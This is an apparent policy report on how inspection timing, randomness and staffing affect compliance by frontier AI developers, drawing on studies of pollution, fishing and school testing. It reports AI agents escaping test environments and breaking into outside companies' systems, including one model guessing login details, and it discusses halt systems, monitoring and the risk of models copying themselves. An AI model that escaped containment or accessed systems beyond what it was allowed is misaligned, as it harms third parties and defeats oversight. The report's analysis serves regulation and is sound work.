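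Karplus and Wu suggest that whether a crackdown stops a violation or merely postpones it depends partly on how easily a company can undo its compliance and what it would cost or save by doing so. A company that has moved its factory won't move it back when the inspectors leave, but a power plant can switch off its scrubber the same evening and save money every day it stays off.

In the crackdown example with 100 firms, 15 inspections a month and a fine of 10 are not enough to deter a firm that must pay 3 every month to comply. Suppose the regulator instead carries out 30 inspections every second month, which raises each firm's expected fine in those months to 3.

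| Regulator's schedule | Complying costs 3 every month | Complying costs 3 once |
|---|---|---|
| 15 inspections every month | No firm ever complies | All firms comply if they look at least two months ahead |
| 30 inspections every second month | All firms comply half the time | All firms comply from the first crackdown onwards |
| 30 inspections in one month, then none | All firms comply for one month | All firms comply permanently |

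If complying has a recurring cost, saving up inspections for a crackdown gets every firm to comply half the time, which is no better than naming 50 firms and inspecting only those. If firms only have to pay for a single installation, one crackdown is enough, and the regulator can then send its inspectors elsewhere. Steady inspections would also work in that case, but only with firms that think ahead.

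If a larger installation costs 12, a firm that expects only one crackdown would rather risk an expected fine of 3. It will buy the equipment only if it expects at least four crackdowns. So a regulator that wants companies to make expensive, permanent changes has to convince them that it will return, and repeated campaigns may succeed for this reason where a single one fails.

Most real duties combine both kinds of cost. Let *r* be what it costs each month to keep complying after the installation, and let *p*₀ be the chance of a penalty after the crackdown. A firm that has already installed the equipment keeps using it if

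*p*₀ × *F* ≥ *r*

The price of the equipment no longer matters, because the firm can't get that money back. If *r* is 0.5, a 5 percent chance of inspection is enough, and the regulator can keep all 100 firms complying with five inspections a month. If *r* is 3, as it might be for a scrubber, the regulator still needs all 30 inspections a month. A crackdown followed by light routine inspection therefore works well only when upkeep is cheap.

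The condition also depends on what firms believe. A firm that hasn't noticed that the inspectors have left acts as if *p*₀ were still high. The city-owned power plants were probably in this position in the first weeks after an inspection.

### Which AI safety duties would last

Nobody has measured how long AI developers comply after a crackdown ends, so we can only infer from the cost of each duty which ones they would keep meeting.

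| Duty | When the developer pays | Likely result after a crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a service with the CAC | Once per service | Lasts for that service |
| Publishing a training-data summary | Once per model, plus updates | Lasts for that model |
| Installing security hardware to protect model weights | Mostly at the start | Lasts if upkeep is cheap |
| Testing each release for dangerous capabilities | With every new model | Fades |
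| Monitoring how people use a model | Every day | Fades |
| Employing safety staff | Every month | Shrinks gradually |

The developer in the earlier arithmetic faces a $1 million fine for each month of violation, and a four-month campaign raises its monthly chance of a penalty from 0.05 to 0.5. Suppose the law requires a $2 million security upgrade and monitoring that costs $200,000 a month, with separate fines for each. Expected fines for skipping the upgrade come to $2 million over the campaign, just enough to make the developer buy it. After the campaign, the expected fine for each violation falls to $50,000 a month. The developer will maintain the upgrade if that costs no more than $50,000 a month, but it will stop monitoring, which costs four times the expected fine.

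Filing is most like Laoganma's new factory, because a company that has gone through the security assessment gains nothing by withdrawing from the register. But its next service requires a new filing, so the company must decide again whether to file.

Testing is less likely to last because it takes time as well as money. A thorough test can delay a launch while a rival releases its own model, so a developer is tempted to cut the tests short each time. Testing one model properly doesn't reduce the time or money needed to test the next, unless the developer can reuse the same tools.

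Safety staff are harder to classify. Their salaries are a monthly cost, but a team takes a long time to rebuild. A developer in China, where the CAC has now run an AI campaign two years in a row, may well find it cheaper to keep its team than to rebuild it. A developer that expects no further campaign is more likely to leave vacancies open or move people to other projects than to fire everyone at once, and an outsider might not notice for a year.

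Monitoring is most like the scrubber, since a developer can own the software and hardly use it. Karplus and Wu suspect that Chinese officials paid less attention to plants that had scrubbers, as though owning one proved the plant was clean. Someone inspecting an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking only that a monitoring system exists. It would be more useful to ask how many conversations the system flagged last month and how many of those a person read.

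On this reasoning, campaigns would secure lasting compliance more reliably on paperwork and hardware than on testing and monitoring. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since a developer is most likely to discover a dangerous capability by testing for it. Regulators could reduce the problem by using a campaign to make developers automate as much of this work as possible. If automation cut the cost of monitoring from $200,000 a month to $20,000, a 2 percent monthly chance of the $1 million fine would be enough to keep the monitoring running.

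## Can developers prepare for the inspector?

A 2 percent monthly chance of a fine keeps a developer's monitoring running only if the developer can't tell which month the inspector will come. Over 50 months, that chance amounts to about one inspection. If the regulator announces the date, the developer can run its monitoring for that month and switch it off for the other 49.

Campaigns and continuous inspection can each be predictable or unpredictable. The Belgian police announced their speed checks, while China's central environmental inspectors visited firms without warning. Illinois's yearly audits will be predictable, but a regulator could pick firms at random each month.

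### One day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air monitors run only one day in six to save money, and it publishes the calendar in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings for 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. This gap is small, about the difference between a weekday and a weekend, but hardly anything except the monitoring calendar follows a six-day cycle. The gap closed after a monitor shut down, and there was none around monitors that ran every day. It was also largest when a bad reading would have had the worst consequences. The gap was more than 7 percent if a county's particle pollution had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero if the air had been clean.

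Local governments probably helped arrange this, because the agency judges whole counties. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a pollution warning on a monitored day, asking people to drive less and save energy. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was also larger in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can easily cut output for a day. Pollution fell on monitored days without rising on the others, so the monitoring data made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

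More frequent monitoring removed most of the problem. Around sites that measured one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs that some places still gamed that schedule. Daily monitoring gave the agency six times as many readings as monitoring one day in six for about twice the money, at about $41,000 a year per site compared with $21,000.

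### Fish sellers who learned the timetable

A randomised experiment in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a study run with the national fisheries agency, covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between several street markets during the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups, either on a fixed timetable or on changing days, and either once or twice a week. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers measured sales by sending people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

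| Inspectors' visits | Fall in the share of stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Predictable | 6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable | 19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | 7 percentage points |
| Once a week | 16 percentage points |

The effect of predictable visits could have been due to chance, but the difference between the effects of predictable and unpredictable visits was statistically significant. Vendors who knew the timetable could sell on other days or at another market.

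They also learned what inspectors overlooked. Some hid the hake in a cooler. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to accept this. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas did one or the other.

This may be why visiting twice as often did not help, since vendors learned more about the inspectors from each visit. The difference between one and two visits a week could be due to chance, and the experiment lasted only a month. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent visits eventually work better, once vendors have little left to learn. Still, the result should worry supporters of resident inspectors, because a developer that watches an inspector work every day will soon learn which files the inspector never opens.

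The researchers' shoppers found the hidden fish because vendors wanted to sell to them. An AI regulator could copy this by testing a chatbot through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer. This method wouldn't work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Cars that recognised the test

A surprise date doesn't help if the firm knows what the test will look like. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the standard laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars released far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Regulators could have run the laboratory test on any day without detecting the cheating. The fraud came to light in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of cars driving on ordinary roads.

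An AI developer could similarly prepare a model for a known safety test by training it on the questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that lets the auditor check later whether a model has trained on the test, and they want auditors to confirm that the model they examine is the one customers get. That confirmation would also catch a developer that copied the Chinese app companies that turned off intrusive features while a store reviewed their apps.

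### When an announcement helps

Keeping the content of an inspection secret can backfire if the inspector has very little time. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams with speed checks. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if an exam could cover anything, so Lazear's analysis favours telling them exactly what they must know, even though they may then ignore the rest.

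Suppose a developer has ten safety duties. Each costs $200,000 to meet, and the developer pays $1 million if an inspector finds that it has neglected one, so it meets a duty only if the chance of a check is at least 0.2. An inspector with time to check two duties should keep the choice secret, because each duty then has a 0.2 chance of a check and the developer meets all ten. If the inspector announced the two, the developer would meet only those.

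Complete secrecy fails, however, when the inspector can check only one duty. Each duty then has a 0.1 chance of being checked, and the developer meets none of them. If the inspector announces which duty he will check, the developer meets that one. He can do better still by naming five duties and secretly picking one of them to check, which gives each of the five a 0.2 chance.

### Random, scheduled or both

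In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) worked out when an inspector should visit a firm. In their model, the firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it.

Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates the firm less than a near one. An inspection *t* years away has a weight of

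*e*<sup>−(*r* + *λ*)*t*</sup>

where *r* measures the firm's impatience and *λ* how quickly quality changes. The firm makes a full effort as long as this weight, averaged over the possible dates of the next inspection, never falls below a threshold *q*. The threshold is higher when effort costs more.

If *r* + *λ* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an inspection 8.3 months away has a weight of 0.5, so scheduled inspections must come at least every 8.3 months. Just before each visit the weight is close to 1, about twice what the firm needs, so the regulator wastes some effort. If inspections instead come at random, on average *m* times a year, the weight is always *m*/(*m* + 1), and an average of one inspection a year is enough.

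The regulator can also combine the two. It could leave every firm alone for six months after an inspection, then inspect 65 percent of them at once and put the rest in a pool for random inspection.

| Schedule | Average inspections per firm per year |
|---|---|
| Every 8.3 months | 1.44 |
| Six months' break, then 65 percent at once and the rest at random | 1.17 |
| Always at random | 1.00 |

In this model, random inspection is the cheapest way to keep firms putting in effort. But a random visit may come a week after the last one, when the regulator has almost nothing new to learn. Varas and colleagues therefore recommend scheduled inspection when the regulator mainly wants information and firms need little extra incentive, random inspection when incentives are the main concern, and a mixture when both matter. For example, aircraft get checks after a set number of flight hours, while American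 restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections.

A regulator of frontier developers has to learn what new models can do and keep companies from cutting corners between releases, which favours the mixture. With only five developers, the 65 percent becomes each company's chance of an inspection at the end of its six months.

This advice seems to conflict with Lazear's, which favours predictable checks when checking is very expensive. But Lazear's inspector may be able to deter only some violations, while Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator will pay for enough inspections to keep every firm at full effort. Their model also assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, so it leaves out concealment, such as hiding hake in a cooler.

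Two models suggest when safety inspections should be scheduled and when they should be random. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that periodic inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones when it mainly delays breakdowns. Most safety work at an AI developer mainly delays breakdowns. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, found that scheduled inspections can achieve the most compliance when the firm must also disclose its own failures. In their model, the inspector suspends regular visits while a firm admits that it isn't complying. California already requires developers to report serious incidents, so if a state could make those reports reliable, it might need fewer surprise inspections.

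### What a developer could tidy up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the information a company's own auditors could use, from organisation charts and safety policies to incident records, system logs and code. An outside inspector could ask for the same information, and a developer with two weeks' notice could improve some of it considerably.

| What the inspector asks about | What the developer could do in two weeks | What might reveal it |
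|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Rewrite it | Earlier dated versions |
| Safety staff | Move people onto the team | Records of who handled past incidents |
| Model to be tested | Offer the best-behaved version | A comparison with the version in use |
| Monitoring | Switch it on and clear the backlog | Dates on which staff read flagged conversations |
| Access to model weights | Remove people who don't need it | Logs of who opened the files last year |

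Choosing which model to show the inspector may be the most tempting of these, because it doesn't require a false document. A developer usually has many versions, including research models and tools for its own staff that have wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

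Records made during the work are harder to fake afterwards. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a developer that deleted its training log would still have to explain what the chips were doing. Several employees may have read an incident ticket and posted dated replies. An access log can show that someone copied a file months before anyone expected an inspection.

But employees can avoid creating a record, for example by discussing an incident over the phone. Monitoring can also be paused when bad results are likely. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined an air monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of deliberately switching off during a traffic jam in 2013. It took 33 percent fewer samples on days when the authorities expected bad air. The researchers also tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found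 clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector should therefore look for logs that stop at times convenient for the developer, as well as for alarming entries.

Employees can also reveal a clean-up that leaves no trace in the files. If a company moves twenty engineers onto its safety team for a fortnight, any of them could report it. California and EU law both include whistleblower protections (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

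### Surprise when the evidence is digital

An AI inspector can announce the date of a visit and still surprise the developer by choosing which past weeks of logs to examine. The developer would then have to comply all year, because it couldn't know which weeks the inspector would pick. A factory inspector has to arrive unannounced, because smoke disperses and can't be checked later.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident tickets and closed 100 of them without investigating. An inspector who reads 200 tickets chosen at random has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the developer chooses the 200, the chance may be zero. Choosing the tickets at random matters much more here than keeping the inspection date secret.

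The method depends on the developer keeping its logs and leaving them unaltered. Ordinary software can already make changes easy to detect. Each new entry gets a short code calculated from its text and the previous code, so altering an old entry makes every later code wrong. If the developer sends the latest code to the regulator each day, it can't rewrite last month's log without detection, and the regulator learns nothing about the log's contents until it asks to see them. The codes don't prove that the entries were true when written or that nothing was left out.

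Surprise inspections still matter for things that logs record badly, such as whether a guard checks badges at a data centre or whether staff know what to do in an emergency. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections and short-notice interviews in the highest of their four assurance levels, along with tamper-evident logs across all of a company's systems. They estimate, with uncertainty, that this level could become feasible in late 2027 if investment begins soon. Most of the difficulty lies in proving that the whole record is genuine, while short-notice interviews need no new technology.

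A surprise inspection needs the developer's permission. Developers and outside evaluators usually negotiate access in individual contracts, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work. A contract can still allow surprise inspections if it specifies in advance what the inspector may see but not when. It should also specify how quickly the company must respond, because a right to see any log is much less useful if the company can take three weeks to produce it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

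Even an inspector with an open account on the company's systems may give some warning. The company can usually see which files he opens, and it can learn where he is looking from a search for one employee's name. The European Commission can make a developer switch off such logging during an evaluation, which would help. An inspector without that power could hide his interest in particular files by also opening many he doesn't need.

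### Access at any time, or after 21 days

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Congress has not passed, would require each very large frontier developer to retain a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", according to a section-by-section summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

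Access at any time would let the verifier sample records without warning. But the developer would hire the verifier, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, and surprise visits would achieve little if the verifier were lenient.

The Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models with a lead time of at least 21 calendar days, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The developer would know that the check was coming and which model it concerned. Scheduled inspection is reasonable if the agency mainly wants to learn what a new model can do, but it would do little to stop a developer from neglecting its safeguards for the rest of the year.

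An announced examination can also do good before it begins. Varas and colleagues note that teachers tend to use surprise quizzes for material that pupils could cram without learning much, and scheduled exams for material that takes sustained study. If a developer spends two months improving the protection of its model weights before an announced examination, the improvements will remain afterwards, but a backlog of unread alerts that it clears in two weeks can start building up again the day after the inspector leaves. A regulator could therefore announce its yearly security examination and check without warning whether alerts are being read.

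## Can any inspector keep up with fast-moving capabilities?

A yearly security examination suits locks and badge readers, which change little in a year. It suits AI models less well, because an examiner can judge one model correctly and still know little about its replacement a few months later. Supporters of continuous inspection see this as a strong reason to keep inspectors in place permanently. Supporters of campaigns reply that regulators have too few experts for that and should send the ones they have where the danger is greatest.

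### How much changes between visits

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and an inspector visits every *T* months. Between visits the measure grows by a factor of

2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a recent value of *d*. It tested how well 20 AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent carried out the experiments. Each model was compared with the best human expert on the task, and a model that matched the expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

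| Time between visits | Growth if *d* = 1.7 months | Growth if *d* = 3.0 months | Growth if *d* = 5.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 times | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| 3 months | 3.4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 11.5 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 133 times | 16 times | 5.3 times |

At the central estimate, an inspector who visits yearly misses a 16-fold growth in capabilities, while one who visits monthly misses a 1.26-fold growth. Frequent visits also protect a regulator that has misjudged the pace. The growth missed between yearly visits could be anywhere from 5-fold to 133-fold, but between monthly visits it is at most about 1.5-fold.

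A regulator can also set its inspection schedule by deciding how much growth to accept between visits. To limit growth to a factor of *g*, it must visit every *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*g*) months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. If *d* is 3, keeping growth below 1.5 times requires a visit about every seven and a half weeks.

### Why efficiency is not danger

In the same experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how much computing time each had used. This measure doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration, so a yearly inspector would miss a 1.8-fold change instead of a 16-fold one. Newer models reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers have improved more slowly.

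Neither one measures risk. The tasks came with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the research literature.

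A model's danger depends on its safeguards and on who can use it as well as on its capabilities, so a model that designs experiments twice as efficiently isn't twice as likely to help someone build a weapon. Danger may also rise in steps. A small improvement could let a model escape from a test environment that had held all its predecessors, while a much larger gain in experimental skill might not affect its chance of escaping.

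According to the November findings on Anthropic, progress had roughly doubled in speed, but METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low.

The estimate of the pace is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, or because its earlier scores were too low. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

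If the pace has doubled, a yearly audit now covers what used to be two years of progress, and auditors would have to come every six months to miss no more than before. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would have to come about every eight and a half months. Lorica reports that METR also guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress keeps accelerating, any fixed interval between inspections will eventually be too long.

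Inspectors also need time to write up what they find. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it assessed. By then, the best models would have become more than twice as efficient on the measure that doubles every three months.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The first real test of official speed began when AI agents broke into outside organisations during their developers' own tests.

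| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models escape a test and interact with RubyGems, which distributes software packages |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three companies' systems |
| 31 July | European Commission officials confirm talks with both developers |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
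| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 September | Google discloses that a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems |
| 14 October | Euronews names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations could open that month or in January |

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) covers the May and September events, and Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) covers those of 30 and 31 July. Stanciuc gives the date of OpenAI's disclosure and relays the Bloomberg report.

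Accounts differ on when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Stanciuc puts the requests in October. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had already gone to developers of the most advanced models. She said one topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which matches the requests of 24 August. Most likely, the Commission wrote to both companies in August and journalists learned their names in October. It may also have sent a narrower request in October, since Stanciuc reports that it wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

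Accounts also differ on how Brussels found out. Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before going public. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief the Commission without telling members of parliament.

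In both accounts, the regulator did not discover the breach itself. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report that the AI Act required about the May incident. A regulator that relies on developers for information can't react faster than they choose to report. In this case, the Commission held informal talks quickly but was slower to take formal action. In early December, four months after the AI Office gained its powers, the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

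A slow investigation can still punish the company and deter others, but it can hardly control the model that caused the incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing market restrictions can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He thought the more important question was which powers could prevent the next incident.

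### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The speed of an investigation matters less if the law doesn't apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the agents escaped while developers were testing them, before any release in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" at that stage. He thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test.

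The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the law during testing, though it could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's breach affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

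These two positions are consistent if the duty applies throughout development but officials penalise a breach only after an escape. In the formula *p* × *F* ≥ *c*, a developer that tests models carelessly would then face a *p* of zero until a model escaped. It would still have some reason to contain its models, because an escape could lead to a fine. But if two developers took the same risks, officials could penalise only the one whose model escaped, and they would have little opportunity to correct either developer beforehand.

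Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the AI Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as placing a product on the market. An AI model can do damage before it becomes a product. Lawmakers could address this most directly by stating that the safety duties apply to internal testing and that officials may inspect it.

In the meantime, the Commission can also use the Code of Practice, which commits OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories, to reassess risks after a serious incident and to report cyber incidents. Pandit suggested checking whether they kept those commitments. According to Soares, Pandit also wanted regulators to specify possible remedies, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer had fixed a safety problem. A court may still have to decide whether the commitments are enforceable for an unreleased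 model.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

A developer can act on its own models much faster than any regulator. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

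No government inspector could respond within 35 seconds by asking for documents. An inspector could, however, test whether the halt system works, read the log of every time staff used it and check whether anyone overrode it. The people who run the models would still make the fast decisions, and the inspector would examine whether they were prepared to make them. A yearly or quarterly visit could cover this work reasonably well, because the halt system should change less often than the models it controls.

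OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. A company in a close race has a reason to resume early, and a voluntary pause does not bind its rivals. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers needed a pause so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to Soares.

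A shared slowdown would ease the inspection problem by lengthening *d* instead of shortening *T*. If a limit on progress raised the doubling time from three months to six, inspectors could visit half as often and miss no more than before. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer. But to enforce them, officials would need a trustworthy measure of capability, and the two results from TasteVal show how much depends on the measure they choose.

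### Checks triggered by events

Regulators could inspect whenever a developer starts a large training run, begins using a model internally, releases it or has an incident, rather than on fixed dates. If they also inspected after each doubling of capability, that would add four checks a year when capability doubles every three months and eight when it doubles every six weeks. Inspections would become more frequent as progress sped up, without a new law.

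Some of these triggers already exist. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. China requires a filing before a service reaches the public. Both the EU and California require reports of serious incidents.

| Trigger | What an inspector could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Security, containment and plans for testing | Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
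| First internal use | Dangerous capabilities and monitoring of staff use | The model may already have escaped during training or testing |
| Public release | The model that customers will get | The developer may have used the model internally for months |
| Serious incident | What failed, and whether rivals have the same fault | The harm has happened, and the developer may not report it |

The United States has already stopped a model that was available to users. China Daily (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models in June 2026, after the Department of Commerce ordered it to do so on national security grounds. Users in Europe and elsewhere also lost access. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, links the intervention to export controls and to concerns that a model could carry out cyberattacks. If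 ARI is right, officials also intervene before a release, without telling developers what triggers a check.

Blockport reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* that the White House was considering requiring government review of the most powerful models before wide release. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which has not passed, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer.

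Under yearly inspection, the developer moves ahead while the inspector tries to catch up. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release its next model until officials had finished examining it, so officials could never fall behind on public releases. However, the delays would put officials under political pressure. If an examination took eleven weeks and a developer had a new model ready every three months, the developer would nearly always have a model waiting for approval, and its customers and investors would complain.

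The developer could also keep using the model internally while waiting. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the other companies escaped during testing, so a check before release would have come too late to stop them. An inspector who asked at the start of testing whether the test environment was closed might have caught the fault. Soares reports that in Google's case, the model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

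Developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run. Jaffe and Sherburn changed only the software around Claude Opus 5.0, so that the model did more thinking between experiments. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, equal to about 1.4 months of progress at the current rate. That gain could be due to chance, but efficiency also increased with the amount of thinking across all four settings the researchers tried. A law that covers only training runs or new releases would miss such improvements, so a regulator that inspects in response to events still needs some routine checks.

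### How many inspectors it would take

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In June, the European Commission announced the appointment of a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the office can also call on (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

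METR's assessment at Anthropic gives some idea of how far 40 people would go. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, Bot Mutiny reports, or about 27.5 weeks of one person's work, to study one question at one company. Suppose a regulator wanted to examine five frontier developers in the same depth, either on one subject or on four, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI-driven research. Rounding up, and ignoring holidays, it would need this many full-time examiners:

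| Time between examinations | One subject | Four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 11 |
| 6 months | 6 | 22 |
| 3 months | 11 | 43 |
| 1 month | 32 | 127 |

Yearly examinations look easy, but quarterly ones would occupy the whole safety unit, which also has other work, such as advising companies and handling incident reports. Monthly examinations of this kind make little sense, because a new team would arrive at each company long before the previous one had finished. However, examiners who return to the same company should need less time on each visit.

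The number of inspectors a regulator needs rises in proportion to the pace of capability improvements. If capabilities improve twice as fast, the regulator must inspect twice as often to miss no more than before, so it needs twice as many people. A government that hired just enough inspectors for 2026 could have too few by 2027.

Recruitment and access to models are probably bigger obstacles than the salary bill. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their human experts' time at $119 an hour, and at that rate 43 full-time examiners would cost about $11 million a year. But public authorities compete with AI companies for the same people, as Bertuzzi notes, and the companies can usually pay more. More staff would also be of little use without access to the models. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according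 to The Next Web.

AI could do part of an inspector's work. In TasteVal, a run by the best model cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The researchers also used an AI auditor to search every run for cheating, and confirmed each suspected case themselves. An inspector could similarly have a model read all 10,000 incident tickets and a person check the ones it flagged. The person should also read a random sample of the rest, because the model can miss things. A developer's own model would be a poor choice for investigating that developer. Automated checks could run every day at little cost. They would help most with records and standard tests, and least with judging whether unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous.

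### Moving experts quickly or arriving too late

Defenders of campaigns can argue that a shortage of experts favors their approach. If a regulator has 40 specialists, stationing eight at each of five developers may leave a team with nobody who understands a new danger well enough. A campaign could bring all the cybersecurity specialists together for a month, send them to every developer with the same questions and then move them to another subject.

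The summer break-ins illustrate this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models had reached real systems during tests, and Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model. In early August, inspectors could have checked how every frontier developer isolates its tests, looking for the same weakness at each. That might have revealed Google's case before 18 September. The Commission's requests for information were a mild version of such a campaign, with security among the main topics.

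Moving experts to the latest danger takes them away from others. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and should also deal with threats to fundamental rights. The same objection applies within safety. After a summer of hacking incidents, a regulator might put all its specialists on containment and miss a model that had become much better at biology.

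The bigger weakness is that campaigns often follow a scandal, which is too late for some harms. Hugging Face could investigate a breach and repair its systems, but nobody can undo deaths from a biological weapon or easily regain control of a highly capable model that has copied itself to computers around the world.

Waiting for scandals works only if dangerous faults first cause small incidents and the regulator hears about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five dangerous faults cause a minor incident first, and that developers report half of those incidents. A regulator that acts only on reports would get early warning of 40 percent of the faults. The Scientific Panel's experts have told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny, and the May incident suggests this worry is realistic. An inspector inside the company could raise the share of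 incidents the regulator hears about, but could do nothing about the one fault in five that gives no warning, which only tests and safeguards that work before an incident can deal with.

A regulator could start a campaign before any scandal, sending a large team when a developer reports a new training run or when tests show an unexpected jump in a dangerous capability. It would still need specialists who already know the company's systems and a legal right to enter without negotiating during the emergency. A small permanent staff can provide both and tell the visiting experts where to look first.
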